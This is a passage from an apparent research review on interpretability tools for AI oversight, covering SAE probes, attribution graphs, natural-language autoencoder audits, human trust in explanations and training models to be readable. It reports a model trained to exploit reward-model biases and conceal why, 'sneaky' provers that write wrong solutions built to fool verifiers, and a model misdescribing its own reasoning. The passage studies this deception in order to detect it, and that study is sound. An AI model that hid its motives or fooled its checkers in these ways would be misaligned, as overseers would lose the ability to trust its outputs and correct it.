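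Some studies have found an advantage for SAEs. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) agrees with an earlier Anthropic result that SAE probes that use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text beat probes on raw activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues had every probe read just the last token, SAE probes were the best method on only 2.2 percent of datasets. Using the same method as the 2025 paper to cover the whole text raised the figure to 19.6 percent, but it fell to 8.7 percent when ordinary probes also had a good way to use the whole text. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the same project, reports that early gains for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a stronger method to compare them with.

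SAEs have disappointed at steering as well as probing. Steering a model means pushing its output towards a chosen concept. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods and found that even simple ones outperformed SAEs.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objects that none of the probing experiments tests whether an SAE describes a model correctly. Even a perfect SAE might not give better classifiers, because a detector that uses a few sensible concepts need not generalise better than one that uses everything. A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is a concept overseers care about, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

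Marks is right about what the experiments measure, and dictionaries are also meant for problems that nobody has thought to label. But this defence would be more convincing if SAEs had many clear successes elsewhere, and Smith and colleagues found few that held up against simpler methods.

One success came from the DeepMind project itself. While looking for features that separated harmful from harmless requests, the team found one for question marks. Only the harmless requests included questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team corrected the data before training the linear probes, so the SAE contributed to their excellent results. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find similar flaws in their own datasets, but could then find the same flaws with an ordinary probe by looking at the texts it scored highest.

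In these cases the label worked as a lead that someone could check against the data.

### The replacement model and its errors

An attribution graph depends on the same kind of features and labels, and adds a claim about how the features affect one another. The graph describes a replacement model, in which Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder in place of the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. The transcoder reads the input to that part and predicts its output as a sum of features. A feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later layer.

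The largest replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built matched the original model's most likely next token on only about half of prompts.

To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore correct the errors. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes adding back, at each layer, the difference between the original output and the transcoder's prediction. The corrected version, called a local replacement model, then gives the same answer as the original model on that prompt. Because the correction guarantees this agreement, it is not evidence that the diagram is right.

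The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which can influence the answer but have no label. An overseer can therefore see how much of the computation the features don't explain. The graph also treats the original model's attention pattern, which determines how much information each token draws from earlier ones, as fixed, so it can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model drew on that word.

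In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they describe in detail are mostly successes, so an overseer should not expect a new prompt to produce an equally clear diagram.

In one of these examples, Haiku correctly answered that 36 plus 59 is 95. According to the graph, one group of features estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed that its last digit was 5 because the numbers ended in 6 and 9, and together these led to 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

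Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, and learned to do addition separately. The school method it described also gives correct answers, so checking the answer could not have revealed the mismatch. Attribution graphs corrected the model's misleading account of its own method. An overseer who gives up on these graphs because they are imperfect may end up relying on less accurate evidence, such as the model's own explanations.

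### Checking the diagram against the original model

The best-known example from the same work is a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas contributing to features for Texas, which contribute to the answer, "Austin". It also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. On its own, the graph is a hypothesis about how Haiku reached the answer.

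To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku and put in features for California. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". They had added nothing about Sacramento, so the model had to supply the capital itself. This result is hard to explain if the Texas features were irrelevant or merely responded to the word "Dallas".

Šekrst and Geld treat this as the best standard available, with the reservation that the features belong to the transcoder. But the researchers read the answer from the original model, so if the transcoder had badly misrepresented the computation, predictions based on it would tend to fail. Scott's planners had no comparable way to find out that their map was wrong before they acted on it.

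But this check works better for a step that the graph shows than for one it leaves out. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this problem in a small logical model whose true workings are known. The transcoder could replace a chain of steps with one-step shortcuts that gave the same output. The usual pressure to use few features encouraged this, presumably because skipping an intermediate step saves a feature.

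If this had happened with the Dallas question, the graph might have shown only the direct path from Dallas to Austin, and nobody would have thought of replacing Texas with California. An overseer would have concluded that the model had memorised the answer when it had worked it out. The same paper gives preliminary evidence from real language models that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour. It would make sense to draw both graphs and, where they disagree, test the disputed step on the original model.

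Philosophers and researchers disagree about what makes a diagram correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that a faithful explanation must match the model's intermediate activations layer by layer, so a graph full of shortcuts is unfaithful even if it predicts the answer well. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. Biologists, similarly, can explain an animal by its organs or its cells. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

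The second standard is more practical for an overseer, as long as the predictions concern the behaviour that matters. A graph with shortcuts may predict the answer to the Dallas question well but be useless for predicting what happens if someone changes what the model has learned about Texas. Whether a diagram is good enough therefore depends on what the overseer will use it for.

The work required is a further limit. Šekrst and Geld point out that each graph takes a great deal of human effort, on top of the computation needed to train the transcoder, while people use a released model billions of times a day. Software has made some of this work easier. The open-source package *circuit-tracer*, hosted on PyPI, draws graphs for models that have transcoders and lets users set features to any value and watch the output change. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other groups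 have also jointly published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. An outside evaluator can use such tools to test a developer's diagram when the model is open, but needs the developer's permission when it is closed.

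## Trials of whether readable summaries help the people who use them

A summary with errors can still help an overseer, while an accurate one doesn't help if it only repeats what the overseer already knows. Researchers can test whether a summary helps by giving it to some overseers, withholding it from others, and comparing their judgements. In the main trials of SAEs and NLAs, the overseer was an AI agent, which can repeat a task a thousand times.

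### Predicting what an edit will do

A user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", evidently caused the mistake, because Gemma made it only once in 30 attempts after researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

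Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected thousands of cases like this one. An AI agent looked through a model's answers, mostly to prompts from real users, for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to test possible causes. From the results, the team wrote claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. For the true claims, the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and for the false ones by at most 15. The false claims were plausible because the agent had thought those edits worth testing.

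A second agent then read the conversation and one claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition, it had no other information. In the other conditions, it could also question an activation oracle, read an NLA's descriptions, or read the labels of the most active SAE features, with up to five requests per claim. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have been running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

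The table shows how well each agent told true claims from false ones, as an AUC (0.5 is guessing), for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

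None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools did not help with claims about Qwen3-8B either. The team allowed more requests and had another model, Claude Fable 5, work on the instructions overnight, but neither change made a difference. The team had no obvious reason to want this result, since Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles and the other three had helped to develop NLAs.

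The agents did take the tools into account. The NLA's text changed Opus's answer on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, and more than four fifths of these changes moved it towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy therefore rose from 74 to 81 percent on the false claims but fell from 73 to 63 percent on the true ones.

The NLA's text usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but it hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge look for explicit statements that one caused the other, and it found them for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer hints appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, so they carried some information. But adding them to the agent's own prediction raised the AUC by just 0.001, presumably because the agent could already detect the same patterns in the conversation.

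In one example from earlier runs, the NLA's text helped an agent predict Gemma's behavior. Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The agent had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its advice if the prompt said that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. From the conversation alone, its estimate was 50 percent. The NLA's text did not mention the difference between models that can write and models that can't, so the agent correctly concluded that the reminder would achieve little and lowered its estimate to 25 percent.

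In the other example, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's text at that point was about famous streamers. The agent decided that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. When it was given only the conversation, the agent had noticed that the name appeared nowhere except in the default setting and had leaned towards the right answer. The agent trusted the summary over the evidence in the conversation, which is substitution in Scott's sense.

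Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the trial is limited because nobody needs a tool to predict the result. Anyone who can run Gemma can make the edit and see what happens. They see the task as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a model's answer. But they chose behaviours that a simple edit could explain, and the effect of a hidden suspicion may not be that simple. Failure on this task is a bad sign for the harder questions, but it doesn't prove that a tool would fail on those too.

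NLAs might also be more useful for suggesting causes than for choosing between them, and their developers recommend using them this way. To test this defence, Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours from the NLA paper, including the Russian replies, to two Claude models that predated the paper and asked them to guess the causes. For every behaviour, each model included the cause suggested by the NLA among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. For the Russian replies, Claude Opus 4.1 guessed faulty training data first in nine of ten. An audit team might therefore have got the same lead by asking a model. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have unintentionally included details that hinted at them.

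### Finding a planted motive

NLAs did better when the conversation did not contain the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training. Those researchers first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, such as liking recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

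The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To win, it had to establish that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented faults in reward models. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the answer, and found text that described the choice as an example of "known reward model biases". SAEs did not reliably help, because they had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

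Some details of the set-up favoured the NLA. It started as a copy of the altered model, so it had absorbed the invented documents before its own training began. A developer auditing its own model would do the same, but an outside evaluator without the model's parameters could not. The team also changed earlier researchers' marking rules because they gave too little credit to reports based on the model's internals. The change was reasonable, but it helps tools that read internals.

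The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned specific habits but never reward models, so an auditor using it could have found the habits without learning why the model had them. Even the NLA for the right layer did not help agents find significantly more of the odd habits. It mainly helped by connecting a habit the agent had already found to the idea of reward-model bias.

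Searching the training data could work just as well. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, they often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. Adding an NLA didn't help them. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and mostly looked there. The NLA did help these agents win more often, so a readout may be most useful to an overseer who is looking in the wrong place.

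### Why the results differ

The agents in the counterfactual trial could read the whole conversation, and the cause they had to find was in it. In the planted-motive trial, nothing in the conversation mentioned an Oxford study, so text about reward models stood out immediately. Karvonen and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow habit tends to leave a conspicuous trace like this, which an auditor can find by looking for concepts absent from the prompt. They found no such anomalies behind Gemma's ordinary mistakes. The NLA's text mentioned the relevant part of the prompt among other things, but did not mark it as the cause.

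The reader's ability also matters. In Bazzani and Mossing's native-language test, Qwen3-8B read NLA descriptions of five points in each of 849 essays, with eight descriptions per point. The essays' writers had nine different first languages. The descriptions helped Qwen, a weak reader, but Opus 4.8 hardly needed them. In the counterfactual trial, the agents were also far more capable than the models they studied.

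Finally, the tests involve different kinds of fact. A writer's native language or a belief about reward models can be present in an activation as the model processes a word, but whether the model would have answered differently without a certain phrase depends on a computation that never took place. Bazzani and Mossing's hint test also involves this kind of counterfactual. They used 438 questions where marking a wrong option had misled Qwen and 438 of similar difficulty where it hadn't. They cite the counterfactual trial as further evidence that activations may contain little information about such counterfactuals.

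On this evidence, an NLA is more likely to help an overseer notice something nobody has mentioned than to explain why a model did what it did. The planted motive may also make NLAs look better than they are, because a motive that emerged gradually in ordinary training might leave a much fainter trace than a set of invented documents about one study.

### Longer training and where to look

In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, longer training made NLAs worse at some auditing tasks, but scores on others kept rising for most of the 500 rounds. Longer training helped an NLA reveal a secret word that researchers had trained a version of Qwen to conceal. It also helped the NLA name a concept that the researchers had added to the activations. The amount of training that suits one kind of audit may therefore be too little or too much for another.

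Bazzani and Mossing point out that an NLA's text may also leave out useful information because the NLA needs more training. An overseer who sees only the text cannot tell this apart from cases where the activation lacks the information or where including it would do little to improve the reconstruction. If the text doesn't mention a motive, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

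The overseer also has to decide which activations to read. Describing each activation is expensive, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A cheaper method is to average the activations over a stretch of text and describe the average. When Bazzani and Mossing did this, the secret word became harder to find as the stretch grew longer, because it showed up mainly at the start of the model's turn. Signs that Qwen had invented information appeared throughout the invented passage, so averaging over the passage made them easier to find. The best way to sample a transcript therefore depends on what the overseer expects to find in it.

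### Does a feeling of understanding end the inquiry?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of people reading NLA text. Studies of other interpretability tools that involve people mainly test whether the tools are easy to use. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), participants wrote phrases to fit descriptions of SAE features. The study used only features with accurate descriptions, so it did not test whether participants could spot an inaccurate one. *ConceptViz* (2025) reports a trial in which 12 computer science students used a program for exploring features, and assesses the program's parts and usability. Neither study shows whether people judge a model better with a readout than without one.

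*The Seductions of Clarity* (Nguyen, 2021) gives a philosophical reason to expect harm. It describes clarity as the feeling that goes with understanding something. People can't investigate everything, so they treat this feeling as a sign that they have investigated enough. Someone who makes a set of beliefs feel clearer than it should can therefore get people to stop before they find its flaws. Nguyen is writing about deliberate manipulation, but fluent sentences about what a model is "thinking" could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

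Nguyen has also applied the idea to metrics such as profits and page views. According to the summary of a talk for the Royal Institute of Philosophy, very clear values set firm boundaries on what matters and make people less willing to look beyond them. Scott's foresters had much the same problem with their yield tables.

If Nguyen is right, people who get an explanation should ask fewer questions even when the explanation is wrong, and they should miss more errors. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions, each with a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and links to sources.

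When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation and no links, participants said 65 percent of the time that they would be likely to ask a follow-up question. With an explanation, this fell to 28 percent. The fall was similar for right answers, from 71 to 28 percent, so participants who saw an explanation were about as ready to stop asking questions when the answer was wrong as when it was right. An explanation of a wrong answer also raised their confidence from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, while the share of questions they answered correctly fell from 21.8 to 17.2 percent. When Theta was right, an explanation raised that share from 67.2 to 78.2 percent.

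These results fit Nguyen's argument well, but some of the fall in questions is sensible. People given a bare answer will often ask "why?", and an explanation deals with that. Earlier work on narrower AI systems, including a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, had already reached a broadly similar result, that explanations make people agree with a system more often whether or not it is right.

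Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, put people in a position closer to an overseer's. They recruited high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a hard Indian entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation, including reasoning traces, which are the text that some models write before they answer.

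| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this only partly. The one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers, but the trace did not, and it helped them accept many more right ones. People who saw no explanation were the most likely to be wrong when they accepted an answer. Seeing both sides seems the best protection against wrong answers, but each group judged only about a hundred of them, so the difference between 54.2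 and 46.9 percent is about seven answers.

The participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5 percent of the traces. Yet a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, without access to how the first model had worked, so people most often felt they understood the process when they read text that was not based on it. This is the strongest evidence here for Nguyen's view, and it should worry anyone who judges a verbalizer by how illuminating its text seems.

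When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. Finding a trace helpful may have made people careless, or people who already believed an answer may have been more inclined to call its trace helpful.

### People shown a model's internals

All of these explanations were meant to justify an answer, whereas an NLA or a probe is supposed to show what is happening inside a model. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, come closest to testing that kind of readout on people. They asked 80 adults to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. About half saw a chart of the chatbot's personality as predicted from its activations, with scores for traits such as empathy, flattery and toxicity. To build the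 chart, the researchers compared a small Llama model's average activations under opposite instructions, for example to respond with compassion or with detachment. They then measured how far a participant's instructions moved the activations in each direction.

People who saw the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others. They also rated the chart very helpful, at 5.98. But they felt no better able to predict unwanted behaviour than the others, and they designed chatbots with much the same personalities. One of the chart's safety scores, for making things up, was also fairly unreliable. In the researchers' own checks, it only weakly followed the level that the instructions asked for.

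Karny and colleagues found higher trust with no measured gain in judgement, as a critic of readable summaries would predict, but this is not strong evidence for the critic's view. The difference in trust only just reached statistical significance, and the change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants misjudged 11 of their chatbot's 15 traits, measured against the chart's own scores, but they made these predictions only before the chart appeared, so the study cannot show whether seeing it would have improved them.

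The study gives little support to Nguyen's argument about when people stop looking. Participants with the chart rewrote their instructions about as often as the others and sent a similar number of messages to the chatbot. In one case the chart raised a useful doubt. A participant who had asked for truth and honesty noticed that the chart gave them little weight, and then saw the chatbot present false information.

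### What keeps readers checking

Some of these studies suggest what leads people to question a clear explanation. Three of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 percent when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred on only three questions, so part of the difference may be due to the questions. But several participants told Kim and colleagues that they had rejected the Brazil answer because the figures didn't add up.

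When answers came without an explanation, adding links to sources also reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78 to 68 percent, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

People may also do better if they can change parts of a summary and see what happens. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes a study in which participants could correct the readable concepts that a model worked through. They made more corrections, and reversed more of them, when the model was inaccurate. They also made fewer corrections over time, which the researchers take as a sign that they had learned how the model behaved. An overseer could do something similar by editing an NLA's text, as in the rabbit-and-mouse experiment.

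Raw NLA text contains many contradictions. For example, one explanation placed the same event at both Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, which gives a reader who notices it good reason to doubt the other details. But someone who summarizes the text for a manager or regulator will probably remove the contradiction, and readers of the summary will lose that warning. To test how much this matters, researchers could plant known errors in NLA explanations, give some readers the raw text and others a tidy summary, and count how many errors each group catches.

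## Experiments that change the model so that it can be read

The two halves of an NLA learn from a model that stays fixed. If the explanations are poor, a developer can keep training the two halves, much as a forester could have drawn up better tables for the same mixed forest. But the developer could also train the model until it is easier to explain. That is closer to planting spruce in rows, and Scott's claims about remaking and loss could then come true for AI.

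Retraining may make a model less capable, which ordinary tests will often reveal. It may also leave the model's abilities intact but remove information that an overseer could have read, and ordinary tests don't measure this loss.

### Moving an activation towards its reconstruction

NLA training makes the rebuilt activation more like the original. Dingeto trained small story models to make the original more like the rebuilt one, which also shrinks the distance between them. At every strength of this new objective, the training removed facts about the story that probes had been able to read. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed the same. Newly trained probes failed too, so the facts were gone from the activations, not just out of reach of the old probes.

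This happens because a reconstruction always lacks something, and an activation that moves towards it loses part of whatever the reconstruction lacks. An invented example shows the effect on the score. Suppose that the activations have a total variance of 100, and that the explanations account for 75 of it exactly and for none of the other 25. At each training step, the unread part of every activation shrinks by a tenth. Variance goes with the square of size, so the unread variance falls to 0.81 of its previous value. After $n$ steps the score is

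$$\text{FVE}_n = \frac{75}{75 + 25 \times 0.81^n}$$

The score starts at 0.75, passes 0.89 after five steps and reaches about 0.997 after 22, when the unread variance is down to about 0.24. The explanations account for the same 75 units of variance throughout, so the score rises only because the unread variance shrinks. An overseer who saw only the score would think the tool had become almost perfect.

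*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) describes the extreme case for a related kind of training, in which a model learns to predict its own representation of a hidden part of the input. If the model gives every input the same representation, its predictions are always right, but the representation contains no information.

The unchanged perplexity suggests that Dingeto's models lost nothing they needed, at least for predicting these stories. The template mentions the place and the object only before the point where Dingeto read the activations, so a model could drop them there without predicting any worse. But a general-purpose model may need a fact to answer a question the user asks much later, even if that fact doesn't help with the next few sentences. Perplexity on short stories would not reveal its loss.

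A probe can also fail when the information is still there. When Dingeto continued training a model, the performance of probes fitted earlier fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. A simple mathematical map between the old and new activations, fitted on about 7,000 unlabeled pairs, restored it. An overseer whose probe stops working should therefore fit a new one before concluding anything, because a new probe works if the representation has only shifted but fails if it has collapsed.

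### Training a model to keep chosen facts readable

Dingeto's alternative, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), also changes the model, but the target comes from outside it. During training, small linear classifiers read the activations at one layer and have to answer questions with known answers, such as which words from a chosen list occurred in the recent text. The model learns to keep their errors low as well as its own:

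$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + w \times \text{classifier loss}$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the classifiers matter. Simplifying the activations doesn't help here, because the classifiers must still classify the facts correctly.

Dingeto measured the increase in prediction loss in nats, the usual unit. An increase of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 1 percent lower on average. In the story models, the loss rose by 0.001 nats, and separately fitted probes could then read the chosen facts perfectly in all five runs. The text from new NLAs trained on these models was correct about the chosen facts almost every time and did not contain the private codes that standard training had produced.

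Dingeto then continued the training of one of the small Pythia models, Pythia-160M, with lists of common words as the chosen content.

| Words on the list | Extra prediction loss (nats) | AUC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 64 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

When Dingeto required the model to keep 64 words readable, any loss in prediction was too small to distinguish from zero. The loss was serious with 512 words, where the correct token became 13 to 18 percent less probable, although the classifiers also had ten times the weight in that version. So requiring too much to be readable did make the model lose something it needed.

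The readable text gained only part of this benefit. On the 64-word version, 44 percent of the words a new verbalizer reported had occurred, compared with 6 percent without RECAP. A probe did far better on the same activations, and could separate the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with an AUC of 0.96. An overseer would do best to use the verbalizer to suggest claims and the probe to check them.

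Someone also has to choose which content to make readable. A monitor did no better with RECAP than without it on the next 64 most common words, which were not on the list. In one experiment with the story models, choosing some facts made the others harder to read, as Scott might have predicted, though this did not happen in Pythia. A poor choice of target can give false reassurance. One set of classifiers for 512 rare words reached a low loss by always answering "absent", and only a new probe showed that nothing had become readable.

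Most of the gain disappeared after 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. Applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it, so a developer would have to keep using them through every later stage of training.

RECAP has a more basic limit for oversight, because it needs a correct answer for each training text. The text shows whether a word occurred, but rarely whether the model suspects a test. A fact that can be read from the model may also have no effect on its behaviour. In Dingeto's experiments, replacing the activation hardly changed what the model did.

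### Models that work through named concepts

A more drastic design makes the model compute its answer from concepts that already have names. Koh and colleagues introduced these concept bottleneck models in 2020. The model first scores the input on each concept, then predicts the answer from those scores alone, often as a weighted sum (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). A model that identifies birds might have to score wing colour and beak shape before naming the species.

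The known weakness of this design is leakage. Because training rewards right answers, it can make a concept's score carry information beyond what its name describes. For example, the score for "yellow wings" might settle at 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for another. An overseer would read both as "yellow wings", while the rest of the model used the difference to tell the species apart. Leakage doesn't hurt the model's performance, but the overseer no longer knows what the score means. Koh and colleagues dealt with it by training the concept part separately and training the rest of the model on the true concepts.

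A fixed list of concepts leaves out much of ordinary language. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model with a list of more than 33,000 concepts. They made the list by extracting hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merging them, then trained a program to label over a trillion tokens of text. Steerling splits each activation into a part made of these concepts, a part made of concepts it learns without labels, and a residual. The score for each possible next token is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

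The concept module takes up 4 percent of the model's parameters. Steerling comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models differ from it in other ways too, so the gap can't be attributed to readability alone. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computation, and report that the module reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) suggests that part of this reduction occurs because the residual in a Steerling-like model learns to avoid information about the named concepts, which reduces its capacity. A design that let the residual reuse this information had an advantage.

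It is harder to tell how much of Steerling an overseer can read. Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction goes through the concept module, but they count unlabelled concepts together with labelled ones. Suppose labelled concepts contributed 1 unit to a prediction, unlabelled ones 8 and the residual 1. The measure would be 90 percent, but labelled concepts would account for only 10 percent of the prediction. Someone would have to label the other concepts afterwards, with all the problems of labelling SAE features.

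### Models with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made models readable without choosing the concepts in advance. After each training step, they set all but the largest parameters to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one parameter in a thousand was nonzero, so each part of the network had few connections to trace.

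The models were trained on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, the team looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. It detects the opening mark and whether it is single or double, and a later layer copies that information to the end of the string.

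Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. When they tested the full model, it made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This gives an overseer very strong evidence that the diagram is right, at least about this one behaviour.

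Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues think it unlikely that they will ever match the most capable models. The team also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Because the researchers measured and published this loss of ability, it isn't the hidden loss that Scott describes. They have also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with learned maps between the two, so that the sparse model can help explain the ordinary one. This leaves the ordinary model unchanged, but the results are preliminary.

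Sparse models do seem easier to read in other ways. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving parameters can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

But the small circuits may be less trustworthy than they look. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then compared some of these circuits with the full models. One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the gender of the first name, but the two names always had opposite genders in the examples used to find the circuits, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name.

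When both names had the same gender, the full model still chose correctly 81 percent of the time. Many of the 77 circuits that Drori examined were almost always wrong, so they must have used the other rule. In another test, about 30 nodes were enough to complete a nonsense task with over 95 percent accuracy. Drori blames the method of removing nodes rather than sparse training itself, and concedes that the method Gao and colleagues used might have given more faithful circuits. Still, an overseer who trusted one of these diagrams would have been wrong about how the model worked, even though the diagram described the circuit accurately.

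### The legibility tax

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues used "legibility" to mean reasoning that is clear and easy to check, a narrower meaning than Scott's. They trained small verifiers to judge whether a solution was correct, "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that a verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers to write wrong solutions that would fool it. As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful provers' solutions and worse at judging the sneaky provers'. An overseer can't tell from the clarity of a solution which kind of prover wrote it.

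The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it learns to write checkable solutions. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) attributes much of this loss to training one model for both correctness and checkability. It proposes leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate the solver's solutions into a form that is easier to verify. In the experiments, this made the solutions more legible without reducing accuracy, but nobody has yet measured the improvement with human readers.

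The solver loses nothing because nobody retrains it. But the overseer now reads another model's version of the solution, which may show that the answer is right without showing how the solver reached it. That is enough for a maths problem, but not for an overseer who wants to know why a model gave a piece of advice.

### Interpretability signals as rewards

The most contested proposal is to reward a model according to what an interpretability tool finds inside it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this at Goodfire to reduce false factual claims by Gemma-3-12B. Probes flagged claims that were probably false, and the model chose whether to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored its retractions and corrections, and these scores became part of the reward. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which training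 could not alter.

The complete system made 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model, but only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer of them in the first place. Another 35 came from the model being more careful after corrections were inserted into its answer as it wrote, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Using the probes to score the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, whereas Prasad and colleagues estimate that using a large language model with web search would have cost about $344,000.

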